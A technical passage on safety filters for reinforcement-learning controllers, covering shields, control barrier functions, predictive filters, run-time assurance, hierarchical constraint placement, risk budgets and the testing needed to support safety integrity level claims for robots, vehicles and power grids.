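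Krasowski and colleagues describe an early shield of this kind, which Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018. The agent ranked several actions, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one. If none of the ranked actions was safe, the shield picked another action at random from those that were. The work of building such a shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, so the method suits small or heavily simplified problems. A robot arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million configurations, even without counting the speeds of the joints.

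### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions avoid dividing the world into discrete states. The designer writes a function h that measures the remaining safety margin and is zero or more in the safe set. For the car, with distance d and speed v, it can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − 0.2v − v²/10

At 13 m and 10 m/s, h is 1 m. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that some available action always satisfies

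dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = kh, with a constant k. The margin may then shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. Older versions of the condition required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, so the car could never have used up any of its margin. (Krasowski and colleagues print the condition without the minus sign, which would be stricter still.)

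At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem. If the machine moves according to ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)u, where u is the command, the problem is to

minimise ½ ‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to ∇h(s) · (f(s) + g(s)u) ≥ −α(h(s))

The solution is the command closest to the policy's that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast. This is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. For the car at 10 m/s, dh/dt = −10 − 2.2u, where u is the acceleration. With k = 10 per second, the constraint is −10 − 2.2u ≥ −10, so u can be at most 0, the same answer as before. With k = 5, u can be at most −2.3 m/s², so the filter begins braking earlier. In both cases the filter leaves harder braking unchanged. (This h allows for the reaction time only by reserving distance for it. A more careful design would model the delay itself.)

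Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that meets this condition keeps the system in the safe set. Such a controller also brings the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. This recovery is useful when the system exceeds a speed limit, but it can't undo a collision.

Finding h is usually the hard part. It was easy for the car because the stopping distance has a simple formula, but according to Krasowski and colleagues, the effort can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The basic program also assumes that motors and brakes have no limits, so a designer has to make sure that the real ones can always deliver what the constraint requires.

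The corrections can also interfere with the task. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes resting points that such filters create. A robot heading straight for a goal behind a round pillar may stop at the pillar's edge and never reach the goal, because standing still is the safe command closest to driving forwards.

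### Predictive filters

A predictive filter plans several steps ahead. It searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. The sequence must obey the model of the machine, every predicted state must be safe, and the last state must belong to a terminal set in which a known controller can keep the machine indefinitely. For the car, the terminal set could be standing still short of the obstacle, and a valid plan would be to hold speed for one step and then brake to a stop.

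If the filter can't find a new plan at the next step, perhaps because the computation fails, it carries out the rest of the old plan as a backup. In the example, the car would brake.

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) applies this principle to robots working near people. At every time step, the shield plans one step of the intended movement followed by a complete stop, and computes all the space that the robot and any obstacles could each occupy during that time. If the two regions never overlap, the robot may take the step. Otherwise it carries out the last stopping movement that passed the check. The shield runs several times for each decision by the policy, so it can interrupt an action that has become unsafe.

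Moving obstacles are harder to handle in the optimisation version, because a place where it is safe to stop now may not be safe later. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include them without losing the guarantee. Predictive filters that allow for disturbances are often limited to linear models when the machine moves fast.

### Which method works best

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and gave every filter the same safe set. On the quadrotor task, the filtered policies never violated the constraints, while policies without a filter still did so after training had converged.

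The experiment is weaker evidence for safety than it sounds, because the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the filters assumed. It shows that the filters work when their assumptions are true, but it doesn't test how often those assumptions hold on a real machine.

In the performance comparison on the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and required the fewest interventions. With projection, small numerical errors left the optimisation without a solution, and the authors do not recommend it to anyone who doesn't already have a barrier function or predictive controller. Deducting a constant from the reward whenever the filter intervened improved the results further.

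Later work qualified this ranking. The masking in the benchmark could handle only box-shaped sets of safe actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extended it to other convex shapes and compared three versions with random replacement. In Seeker, where the agent has to reach a goal behind an obstacle, replacement had an average return of −60, while the masks' averages ranged from −20 to +19. On two quadrotor tasks the methods performed about equally. Safe actions made up about 70% of all actions in Seeker but 28% and 25% in the quadrotor tasks, so masking may help most when it leaves the agent many actions to choose from. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites replacement as the best performer in the earlier benchmark, but this result evidently depends on the task.

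One explanation for projection's poor performance is that it can turn different unsafe actions into the same safe one. In the car example, requests for +1, +2 and +3 m/s² all become 0, so they earn the same reward and training gets no signal about which was closest to safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It does more harm when the projection is part of the policy network than when the agent experiences it as part of its environment, because the calculation that adjusts the network's weights no longer indicates which direction leads back to safe actions. With projection in the network, some training runs on the harder tasks failed to converge. An extra penalty that grew with the size of the correction largely fixed this, and the improved version matched or beat projection in the environment, but training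 took 3 to 12 times as long.

Penalties for interventions can be hard to set. In one of Thumm and colleagues' navigation tasks, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the shield intervened. A penalty of 0.1 taught the agent to avoid interventions above all else, and its performance collapsed. Their alternative checks the whole intended action in advance and replaces it with a milder one if it would probably trigger an emergency stop.

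Small differences between these methods warrant caution. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate published comparisons of safe and ordinary learning. They found that some studies had given the safe agents easier starting positions or had tuned only the safe method. When they corrected for such advantages, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

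### Why safety engineers favour a separate filter

The idea of supervising an unverified controller is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine until a monitor detects that its next command would take the machine out of the safe set. A simpler backup controller then takes over:

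command = the complex controller's, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; the backup's, otherwise

Aviation engineers call these designs run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller was a human, but the system would have worked the same way with a neural network at the controls.

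A separate safety filter appeals to functional safety engineers because it changes which component they have to certify. If the policy alone keeps the car from hitting things, it performs a safety function, and its developers need evidence about millions of learned weights. With a filter, the integrity claim applies instead to the filter and the sensors and brakes it depends on. Engineers can write a specification for "block any action that leaves less than the stopping distance", trace it to a few lines of code, and test it. They don't have to repeat this work each time developers retrain the policy. A filter can also work underneath a hierarchy of learned controllers, since it only needs the final command.

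This works only if a fault in the policy can't disable the filter. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) presents separating the filter from the policy as a way to isolate unverified components. Under IEC's guide, one part of a control system can have a lower safety integrity level than another only if the parts are independent in a similar way.

The policy's quality still matters, because a policy that makes the filter intervene more often can raise the safety integrity level the filter must meet. Hobbs and colleagues therefore warn that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

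Some researchers now train the filter as well. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses proximal policy optimization to train a filter, penalizing it for violations. *FAITH* (2026) learns filters for systems too complex for a hand-written one. In one of its test environments, a policy with the learned filter was safe 99.98% of the time. Learned filters may be the only option for some machines, but they lose much of the advantage of a hand-written filter, because engineers again have to verify a neural network.

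### When the assumptions fail

Now suppose that the car's range sensor reads 1 m too far. The car is 13 m from the obstacle, but the filter receives a distance of 14 m. It would now approve an acceleration of more than 4 m/s². Even if the policy only holds its speed, the filter approves this at a true distance of 13 m and again at 12 m, and orders full braking at 11 m. The car needs 12 m to stop, so it is still moving when it reaches the obstacle, at

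√(2 × 5 × 1) ≈ 3.2 m/s

or about 11 km/h. The filter did its arithmetic correctly at every step, and a more careful policy wouldn't necessarily have helped if it used the same sensor.

If the engineers know that the error never exceeds 1 m, they can subtract 1 m from every reading. This restores the guarantee, but the car brakes a metre earlier than necessary when the sensor is accurate. No such correction works for an obstacle that the sensor misses completely.

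*Less Manual Work for Safety Engineers* (Dantas, Kondeva and Nigam, 2020) applies conventional hazard analysis to a cruise control system that may accelerate or brake wrongly because of a wrong distance, a wrong speed or a wrong calculation. A safety monitor on the calculation deals with only the last of these causes. The hazard counts as controlled only when all three causes are controlled, so the distance sensor needs its own protection, such as a second sensor of a different type.

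Monitors can also check perception. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested one that checks whether a pedestrian detector's outputs stay consistent over time. In 100 difficult simulated scenarios with rain, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without any internal warning. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. With only 31 failures to judge from, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 21%, whereas even SIL 1 allows a protective function to fail on at most 10% of demands.

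In both missed cases, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that no true pedestrian may be labelled a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it contains the true label of each object, which a car on the road does not have.

The model of the machine can be wrong too. If a wet road reduces the car's braking to 4 m/s², it needs 14.5 m to stop. A filter designed for 5 m/s² will intervene only when the obstacle is 12 m away, and the car will hit it at about 4.5 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers everything the real system might do, including disturbances. Engineers can compare the model with recorded behaviour, but they won't find this error in recordings from dry roads.

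Finally, the filter needs a safe state that it can always reach. Thumm and colleagues' shield relies on a complete stop, which suits a robot arm but not a drone in flight. Another driver can still hit a stopped car, so designers often settle for a weaker guarantee that doesn't cover collisions others make unavoidable.

Allowing for all these uncertainties makes a filter more conservative. A designer who assumes wet roads and a 1 m sensor error must reserve 15.5 m for a car that needs 12 m in good conditions. A few more such allowances could make the car useless in traffic. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a filter that is too conservative might permit only trivial behaviour, such as standing at the side of the road forever.

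### Policies that depend on their filter

Developers often use the filter during training as well, so that the agent can explore without causing damage. But the agent then never experiences the consequences of its unsafe actions, so it may not learn to avoid them.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to measure this effect. In their main task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from another and must come within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft gets closer. After training, the researchers tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. The table gives results for one type of filter and one learning algorithm, averaged over ten seeds.

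| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained without the penalty succeeded 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. Presumably many of them relied on the filter to brake. The penalty reduced this dependence but didn't remove it, and it also lowered success with the filter on. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did equally well with or without the filter. Whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed, so a developer can't rule out dependence from one good training run. Of the methods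 tested, training without a filter and penalising violations most reliably produced agents that worked without one, but this is practical only in simulation.

Dependence on the filter matters less if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as any safe policy. The proof assumes a filter that prevents every violation and never intervenes unnecessarily, so it doesn't cover the cautious filters engineers build in practice.

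Experiments also favour training the policy with the filter. In *FAITH*, return fell when the policy had not trained through the filter, because the policy had not adapted to the corrections. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), game-playing robots learn tactics that rarely trigger the filter, and the paper treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. *Learning When to Act* (2026) switched off both the filter and its penalty on three control tasks, and performance fell on all of them. Because it removed both at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

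The more a policy relies on the filter, the less credit engineers can give the policy for functional safety. Suppose the filter fails on 1% of demands. If the policy needs it on one mission in 100, a dangerous event gets through on about one mission in 10,000. If the policy has learned to rely on the filter and needs it on every second mission, the figure is one in 200. Both policies might look equally safe in a short test with the filter on, so developers should also test the policy in simulation with the filter off, and record how often the filter has to act.

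## Splitting the constraint between levels in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a controller into a higher level, which picks subgoals or skills, and a lower level, which carries them out. Safety engineers find this division attractive because they already build machines from parts that they can test separately. But developers must decide which level has to respect a safety constraint. Researchers have tried putting the constraint in the plan, the skills, the subgoals or a filter beneath the lower level, almost always in simulation. Each choice leaves some hazards uncontrolled, and risks that look small for one skill add up over a mission.

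### Options, subgoals and time scales

Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch a box from a distant shelf. Its higher level might choose among skills such as driving to the end of an aisle, crossing to the next one and picking up a box. The formal version of a skill is an option. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) defines an option by the states in which it may start, the policy that picks actions while it runs, and the probability that it stops in each state it reaches. Once chosen, an option keeps control until it stops.

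In another common design, the higher level outputs a subgoal, such as a position two metres ahead, every k steps. The lower level receives its own reward for getting close to the subgoal, so a single lower-level policy can work for every subgoal.

The two levels work on different time scales, which helps the agent account for distant consequences. At 20 steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a single-level agent gives harm 25 seconds away less than 1% of its full weight. If a higher level decides every 50 steps and the discount applies once per decision, the same harm is ten decisions away and keeps about 90% of its weight.

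Researchers mostly adopted hierarchies to make learning faster. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* cites findings that better exploration is a primary benefit of hierarchy. A robot explores more aisles by trying random skills than by trying random motor commands, which make it jitter on the spot.

Safety engineering provides a separate argument for hierarchy. Fraunhofer's *Hierarchical structures can be the key to safe and efficient AI systems* points out that car and aircraft makers traditionally design safety-critical systems as modules. This makes the systems easier to maintain, allows redundant modules, and helps engineers trace a failure to its source. If the warehouse robot clips a shelf, its log shows which skill was active, and developers can retrain that skill without changing the others. An analyst who divides a mission into phases, as in RL-STPA, can also match the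 phases to parts of the controller.

These advantages depend on where the boundaries between skills lie. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) object in *HMARL-CBF* that the skills in earlier hierarchical methods have no interpretable meaning and no safety guarantees. An engineer can write a requirement for "cross the aisle", but not for a movement pattern that a network learned and nobody can name.

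### Constraints on the lower level

In *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann (2023) argue that hierarchical methods, and reinforcement learning in general, have seen limited real-world use partly because they lack effective ways to make agents obey safety requirements encoded as constraints. They say that such constraints are commonly used to define a system's functional safety.

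Benchmark results support the first point, since constrained algorithms often exceed their limits or lose most of their reward. The second point overstates what constraints can cover, because a functional safety requirement also covers reliability and hardware.

In their design, the higher level plans where to go, and the lower level learns to get there within the constraint. In simulation, this agent respected the constraint and kept its performance, even in scenarios where a flat policy (one without levels) did worse at its task when it tried to prioritise safety. The same group had obtained a similar result a year earlier in *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022). They added a safety layer that modifies the lower level's policy, and their simulated robot retained more of its performance than a constrained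 flat model.

A likely reason is that a penalised flat agent often learns to stand still before it has found the goal. With a planner above it, the lower level always has a target nearby and can earn reward without a long, risky search. However, a planner without its own constraint may keep choosing routes through hazards, and the lower level then has to break the constraint or fail to reach the target.

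Ahmad and colleagues also constrain the lower level, but at every step instead of on average. In their traffic simulations, the higher level learns to coordinate the driving skills that many cars choose. Each skill solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Control barrier functions set hard safety limits in this problem, and progress towards the end of the skill is a soft goal, which the car gives up first if the two conflict.

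The paper proves that these skills are safe as long as the barrier constraints hold, but it assumes that each constraint is already satisfied when it first applies. In tests on road networks where cars' paths cross, the method achieved success and safety rates of at least 95%. This is a good result for dense traffic, but a failure rate of up to 5% is surprising for a method with a safety guarantee. The simulator also counts leaving the road as a failure, so collisions may not account for all the failures.

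The assumption about new constraints may explain some of it. In these tests, a crashed car stays on the road as an obstacle for two seconds, and a new car immediately appears somewhere. A car that needs 12 m to stop can't satisfy a new constraint if a wreck appears 8 m ahead.

Some designs don't use learning at the lower level. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control* (Studt and Schildbach, 2025), a learned policy picks target points and model predictive control plans the movement. In a simulated predator-prey game, this did better on reward and safety than end-to-end learning or a learned policy with a predictive shield. The controller is meant to keep agents 3.5 m apart and 2.5 m from obstacles, but it may break both distances, at a penalty, when it would otherwise find no solution. An engineer would need to know how often and by how much it breaks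 them before counting either distance as a safety requirement.

### A filter under a power-grid controller

The lower level can also be just a filter. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trains a higher-level policy to choose between disconnecting a transmission line and doing nothing. A deterministic filter simulates the next step and blocks any action that would load a line beyond 98% of its thermal limit. If the filter blocks an action, the controller does nothing.

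Malik tested the controller in simulation on a small grid with a forced line outage, and on a 118-node grid that was not used in training. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. A peak loading of 1 means a line has reached its thermal limit.

| Controller | Small grid: steps survived | Small grid: peak loading | Small grid: vetoes | Large grid: steps survived | Large grid: peak loading | Large grid: vetoes |
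|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Filter without hierarchy | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchy without filter | not reported | not reported | not reported | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The combined design did much better in the outage test. On the large grid, however, the flat policy also survived all 200 steps, with almost the same peak loading. This doesn't fit Malik's conclusion that flat reinforcement learning is insufficient for grid control, at least without an outage. The large-grid comparison apparently averages only five episodes, and the paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, so small differences deserve little weight.

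The small-grid results also contradict the claim that the filter enforces safety regardless of the policy's quality. With a flat policy above it, the filter let the average peak loading reach 1.14, well over the limit it was supposed to enforce. One reason may be that doing nothing isn't always safe. After an outage, the remaining lines may already be overloaded, and a controller that vetoes every action leaves them that way. The filter also looks only one step ahead, and Malik acknowledges that it could miss overloads that spread with a delay.

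### Constraints on the plan

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, put the constraint in the higher level. In their method, CoSHRL, the lower level learns to travel between nearby points without applying the constraint. It also learns the distribution of costs for each short trip, including the probability of high costs.

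The higher level is a search algorithm that grows a tree of waypoints from the start towards the goal. Before adding a branch, it combines the cost distributions of all the trips along that path. It rejects the branch if the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, would exceed the limit. If a new hazard analysis lowers the limit from 10 to 4, engineers only have to run the search again, whereas a Lagrangian method would need new training.

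Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL in a simulated maze where each step in a hazard zone adds 1 to the cost. CoSHRL reached the goal on nearly every run, while two flat constrained methods almost never did. With cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, the cost exceeded the limit on 4%, 6% and 6% of runs.

In a second test, each step in the zone had a random cost of 0, 1 or 2, and the limit of 10 applied to the average cost over the worst 90%, 50% or 10% of runs. SORB, an earlier hierarchical planner without constraints, was the baseline.

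| Planner | Average cost over the constrained share of runs | Runs with a cost above 10 | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, worst 90% constrained | 8.47 | 16% | 47.8 |
| CoSHRL, worst 50% constrained | 9.20 | 11% | 48.6 |
| CoSHRL, worst 10% constrained | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |
| SORB, no constraint | none | 30.5% | 53.0 |

Constraining the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% more than halved the share of runs above 10 and lengthened the path by less than 2%. But this strictest version exceeded its own limit by 21%. Lu and colleagues call the violation slight and attribute it to the network cutting off the long tail when it approximates the cost distribution. Safety requirements depend on accuracy in the tail, because the tail contains the rare, severe outcomes.

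Ascari and colleagues also constrain the higher level, but they adjust the choice of options instead of searching for a path. Their method learns the probability that an option will finish safely, which they define as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. An option with 40 steps that are each 99.9% safe is therefore about 96% safe. This lets the higher level detect dangers that a step-by-step shield would detect only when the agent was next to them.

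The shield then multiplies the policy's preference for each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to one. It discourages dangerous options without blocking them. Suppose the policy prefers a 50% safe option with a probability of 0.9 to a 99% safe one with a probability of 0.1. The shielded policy still picks the dangerous option 82% of the time:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.82

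Further training should shift the policy's preferences, and it did in the experiments. The agent drove across a simulated city grid using four options, each of which took it to the next junction in a different direction. On the larger map, a version that learned the safety estimates during training had 83% fewer violations than a Lagrangian method that used the same options. A version that had learned the estimates beforehand had almost no violations.

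On a smaller map, where the agent sometimes kept sliding in its previous direction, the two versions had 75% and 98% fewer violations than a shield that checked single steps. These results are comparative, and the conditions were favourable because the safety rules were correct and the sensors had no noise.

### Subgoals that are safe but unreachable

Even when a planned path avoids every obstacle, the agent can stray from it and collide. *HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) addresses this by learning a function that estimates the region around a subgoal from which the lower-level controller reliably reaches it. The planner can then account for what the controller can do.

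The two levels may conflict because they use different models of the machine. *Contract-based hierarchical control* (2025) notes that higher levels usually have simpler models, which can make actual behaviour differ from the plan and create safety risks. A warehouse planner might model the robot as a point that stops instantly, while the loaded robot needs two metres to stop. The paper adds that different teams, or even different companies, often design the two levels. Somebody then has to specify how far the lower level may let the robot stray from a path, so that the planner can keep at least that much clearance.

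Keeping subgoals close to the agent is a simple way to avoid impossible ones. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) limits the higher level to subgoals that the agent can reach within k steps. It proves that this restriction does not lower the best achievable performance if the environment is deterministic and the lower level is optimal, because for any distant subgoal, a nearer one can lead the lower level to take the same actions. The restriction does not account for whether the agent can reach the subgoal safely.

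*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) builds on this method and adds safety checks at both levels. Its agent, ITES, learns a cost model, which estimates how likely a state is to be safe, and a world model, which predicts the result of each action. The higher level is trained to choose subgoals that the cost model rates as safe. The lower level is trained on imagined movements towards the subgoal, with a penalty if they lead somewhere dangerous. The second check matters because a robot might, for example, accelerate too hard on its way to a safe subgoal.

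At first the researchers judged subgoals by the cost model alone, and the higher level learned to choose safe places that the lower level could not reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. They corrected this by adding an estimate, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, of the cost from each subgoal to the end of the episode. The cost of a bad detour then counts against the subgoal that caused it.

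The lower-level check is also limited, since it tests each imagined movement at only one random step. It does this because adding up the cost of every step made training unstable and increased prediction errors. If subgoals are ten steps apart and the robot cuts through a hazard for one of the nine steps that can be drawn, only about one check in nine will catch it. The penalty still has an effect over many checks, but it penalizes a brief danger only on average.

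Gorbov and colleagues report higher success rates than existing safe methods on long simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, with costs within the budget for every random seed. Both safety checks are weighted terms in the training objective, so they discourage unsafe subgoals but don't rule them out. The models also need training data, so ITES begins with 30,000 random steps, which would be unsafe on an unprotected real robot.

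Moving objects create a further problem, because a place that is empty when the higher level picks it may have a forklift in it when the robot arrives. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, observe that subgoal methods were designed for static environments and struggle with things the agent doesn't control. They attach a time to each subgoal, so the higher level can specify when the robot should arrive as well as where.

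### Dividing a risk budget

Suppose the warehouse mission consists of ten skills in a row, and each has a 1% chance of causing harm. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm on a mission is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If ten skills each have a 1% risk of failure and their failures aren't independent, the mission risk can be anywhere from 1%, when all ten fail on the same missions, to 10%, when no two do. The mission risk can never exceed the sum of the skills' separate risks, so developers can keep it at or below 1% by allowing each skill 0.1%. Assuming independence would raise that allowance only to 0.1005%, so there is little reason to rely on the assumption.

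The shares don't have to be equal. If crossing the aisle is much harder to make safe than the other nine skills, it could get 0.55% and the others 0.05% each, which also adds up to 1%. A hierarchy makes this division possible because the skills are separate parts and are tested separately.

Testing the skills separately takes many more runs than testing the whole mission. About 300 missions without harm are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the mission risk is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that one skill's risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without harm, or 30,000 for all ten skills. If each skill lasts a tenth of a mission, the separate tests take ten times as much running time as the mission test. But developers might reuse the results when they combine the same skills into a different mission.

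The number of skills may also vary. A robot that finds an aisle blocked might use 30 skills instead of ten, and at 0.1% each its risk could reach 3%. The higher level must therefore track how much of the budget it has used. A planner that resets its budget to 1% for the rest of the mission after each skill could take a 1% risk ten times, which brings the total back to 9.6%.

*Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (2023) describes a planner that updates the remaining budget with the expected cost of each step while an option runs. The paper shows that if every option stays within its assigned budget, the whole plan satisfies its constraints, even if the search has to stop early. Relying on this guarantee therefore requires showing that each option stays within its budget. The planner calculates the remaining budget from expected costs, so the result is only as accurate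 as the model that predicts them.

Dividing a budget is harder if both levels learn. Lu and colleagues explain that the higher level would have to set cost limits that never add up to more than the total budget, and the lower level would have to perform well under any limit it received. They conclude that existing results in constrained reinforcement learning support neither, so CoSHRL uses a search at the higher level.

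*Learning Adaptive Display Exposure for Real-Time Advertising* (2018) had already applied a similar approach to online advertising. A learned higher level chooses a constraint for each stretch of a sequence of requests, and a lower-level policy works within it. Occasional constraint violations are much easier to tolerate in advertising, where they may mean an overspent budget, than in a factory.

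CoSHRL avoids fixed shares by combining the cost distributions of successive trips, but the calculation it uses, convolution, is valid only if their costs are independent. Suppose two trips each cost 0 with a probability of 90% and 6 with a probability of 10%. If they are independent, both are expensive on 1% of runs, and the average over the worst 10% is

(1% × 12 + 9% × 6) / 10% = 6.6

If a wet floor raises the cost of both trips on the same runs, the average is 12. With a limit of 10, the planner would accept this path and exceed the limit. Adding the two trips' CVaR values gives 6 + 6 = 12 without assuming independence. However, this sum is more cautious and would also reject some acceptable paths.

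An hourly limit, such as the 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour that SIL 2 allows, is easier to divide. If the robot runs one skill at a time and every skill stays below that rate while it is active, so does the robot as a whole, however many skills it has. Functions that run at the same time still have to split the limit between them.

Switches between skills also need a share of the allowance, because each one adds risk. If the robot changes skill 600 times an hour and developers reserve half of the SIL 2 allowance for switching, the probability of a dangerous failure at each switch must be at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

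### Hazards at the hand-over

The risk of a skill depends on the state in which it starts. Suppose the skill of picking up a box has a 0.1% risk when the robot is standing still, and a 5% risk when it is still rolling. If the driving skill before it leaves the robot rolling on one mission in ten, the actual risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

or nearly six times the allowance. Both skills could have passed their own tests. The driving skill never hit anything, and the testers of the picking skill started every run with a stationary robot.

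Adding up separate risks is therefore valid only if each one was measured from the states that occur on real missions. The safest rule is that a skill must end only in states from which the next skill has been shown to start safely. The formal definition of an option allows this because it includes a set of permitted starting states. In Ascari and colleagues' experiments, however, the agent could select any option in any state.

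Their definition of option safety also covers only what happens before the option ends. An option can therefore have a perfect score even if it brings the car to a junction from which every continuation is dangerous. The next option will have a low score, but by then the car is already at the junction. On the map with sliding, the first step of a turn may carry the car further in its old direction. The danger depends on the direction the car came from, but the agent observes only the car's coordinates and whether it is school time, when pedestrians are on the road. Two arrivals at the same junction can therefore look identical to the agent even though their risks differ.

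Skills can also interfere with each other when the hand-over between them works correctly. A mobile robot's driving skill may be safe at 1.5 m/s and its arm safe when fully extended, yet the robot could tip over if it drives at that speed with the arm out. One skill may leave a pallet where it is otherwise harmless but hides people from the next skill's sensor. Tests of each skill alone would miss both hazards. Analysts have to examine the whole machine to find them, and then derive constraints that no single skill can satisfy, such as a speed limit that depends on the arm's position.

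### Retraining one level

The higher level bases its choices on estimates of what the lower level does, and these become outdated when the lower level changes. Suppose the higher level has learned that crossing an aisle carries a 0.1% risk. If the lower level then learns to cross faster and the risk rises to 0.5%, the higher level will keep choosing crossings based on the old estimate until it has collected enough new experience, which could take thousands of crossings at these rates.

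ITES trains both levels together, so the recorded cost of a subgoal reflects how the lower level behaved when the cost was recorded. Ahmad and colleagues update the two levels alternately and find that this performs about as well as training them in sequence. The comparison doesn't show whether the higher level's risk estimates stay accurate during training. In their design, the barrier functions keep working as the levels change, which is an advantage of enforcing the constraint separately from the learned estimates.

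CoSHRL avoids the problem by finishing the lower level first and freezing it, so the cost distributions describe the same policy that will carry out the plan. But the lower level then can't improve where the planner needs it to. Occasionally it wrongly classifies a point as unreachable, and the search finds no path to the goal. Lu and colleagues suggest letting the planner request more training when this happens. Any retraining would change the lower-level policy, though, so developers would have to measure its cost distributions again before they could trust the limit on any path, even in parts of the building where the robot had worked well before.

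## What it takes to show that a learned controller meets a safety integrity level

Engineers would have to run one machine for about 340 years without a failure to show by testing that a continuously operating controller fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. Simulators can produce that many hours in days, but the result depends on how closely the simulator matches the workplace. Engineers can also prove properties of small neural networks, analyse simplified models and search for failures. None of these methods is enough by itself to show that a controller meets a safety integrity level (SIL), and retraining the policy invalidates much of what they have shown.

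### How many hours without a failure

Suppose a learned policy keeps a robot arm slow near people, and its dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers choose T so that a controller exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

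For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the resulting figures for each SIL.

| Level | Demands without failure, 95% confidence | Hours without failure, 95% confidence | The same hours on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,420 years |
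| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,200 years |

The required number of demands is much easier to reach. Testers can open a gate 300 times in a day, so the amount of testing doesn't rule out a SIL 2 claim for a function that acts only on demand. They would still have to show that their 300 demands are a fair sample of the real ones.

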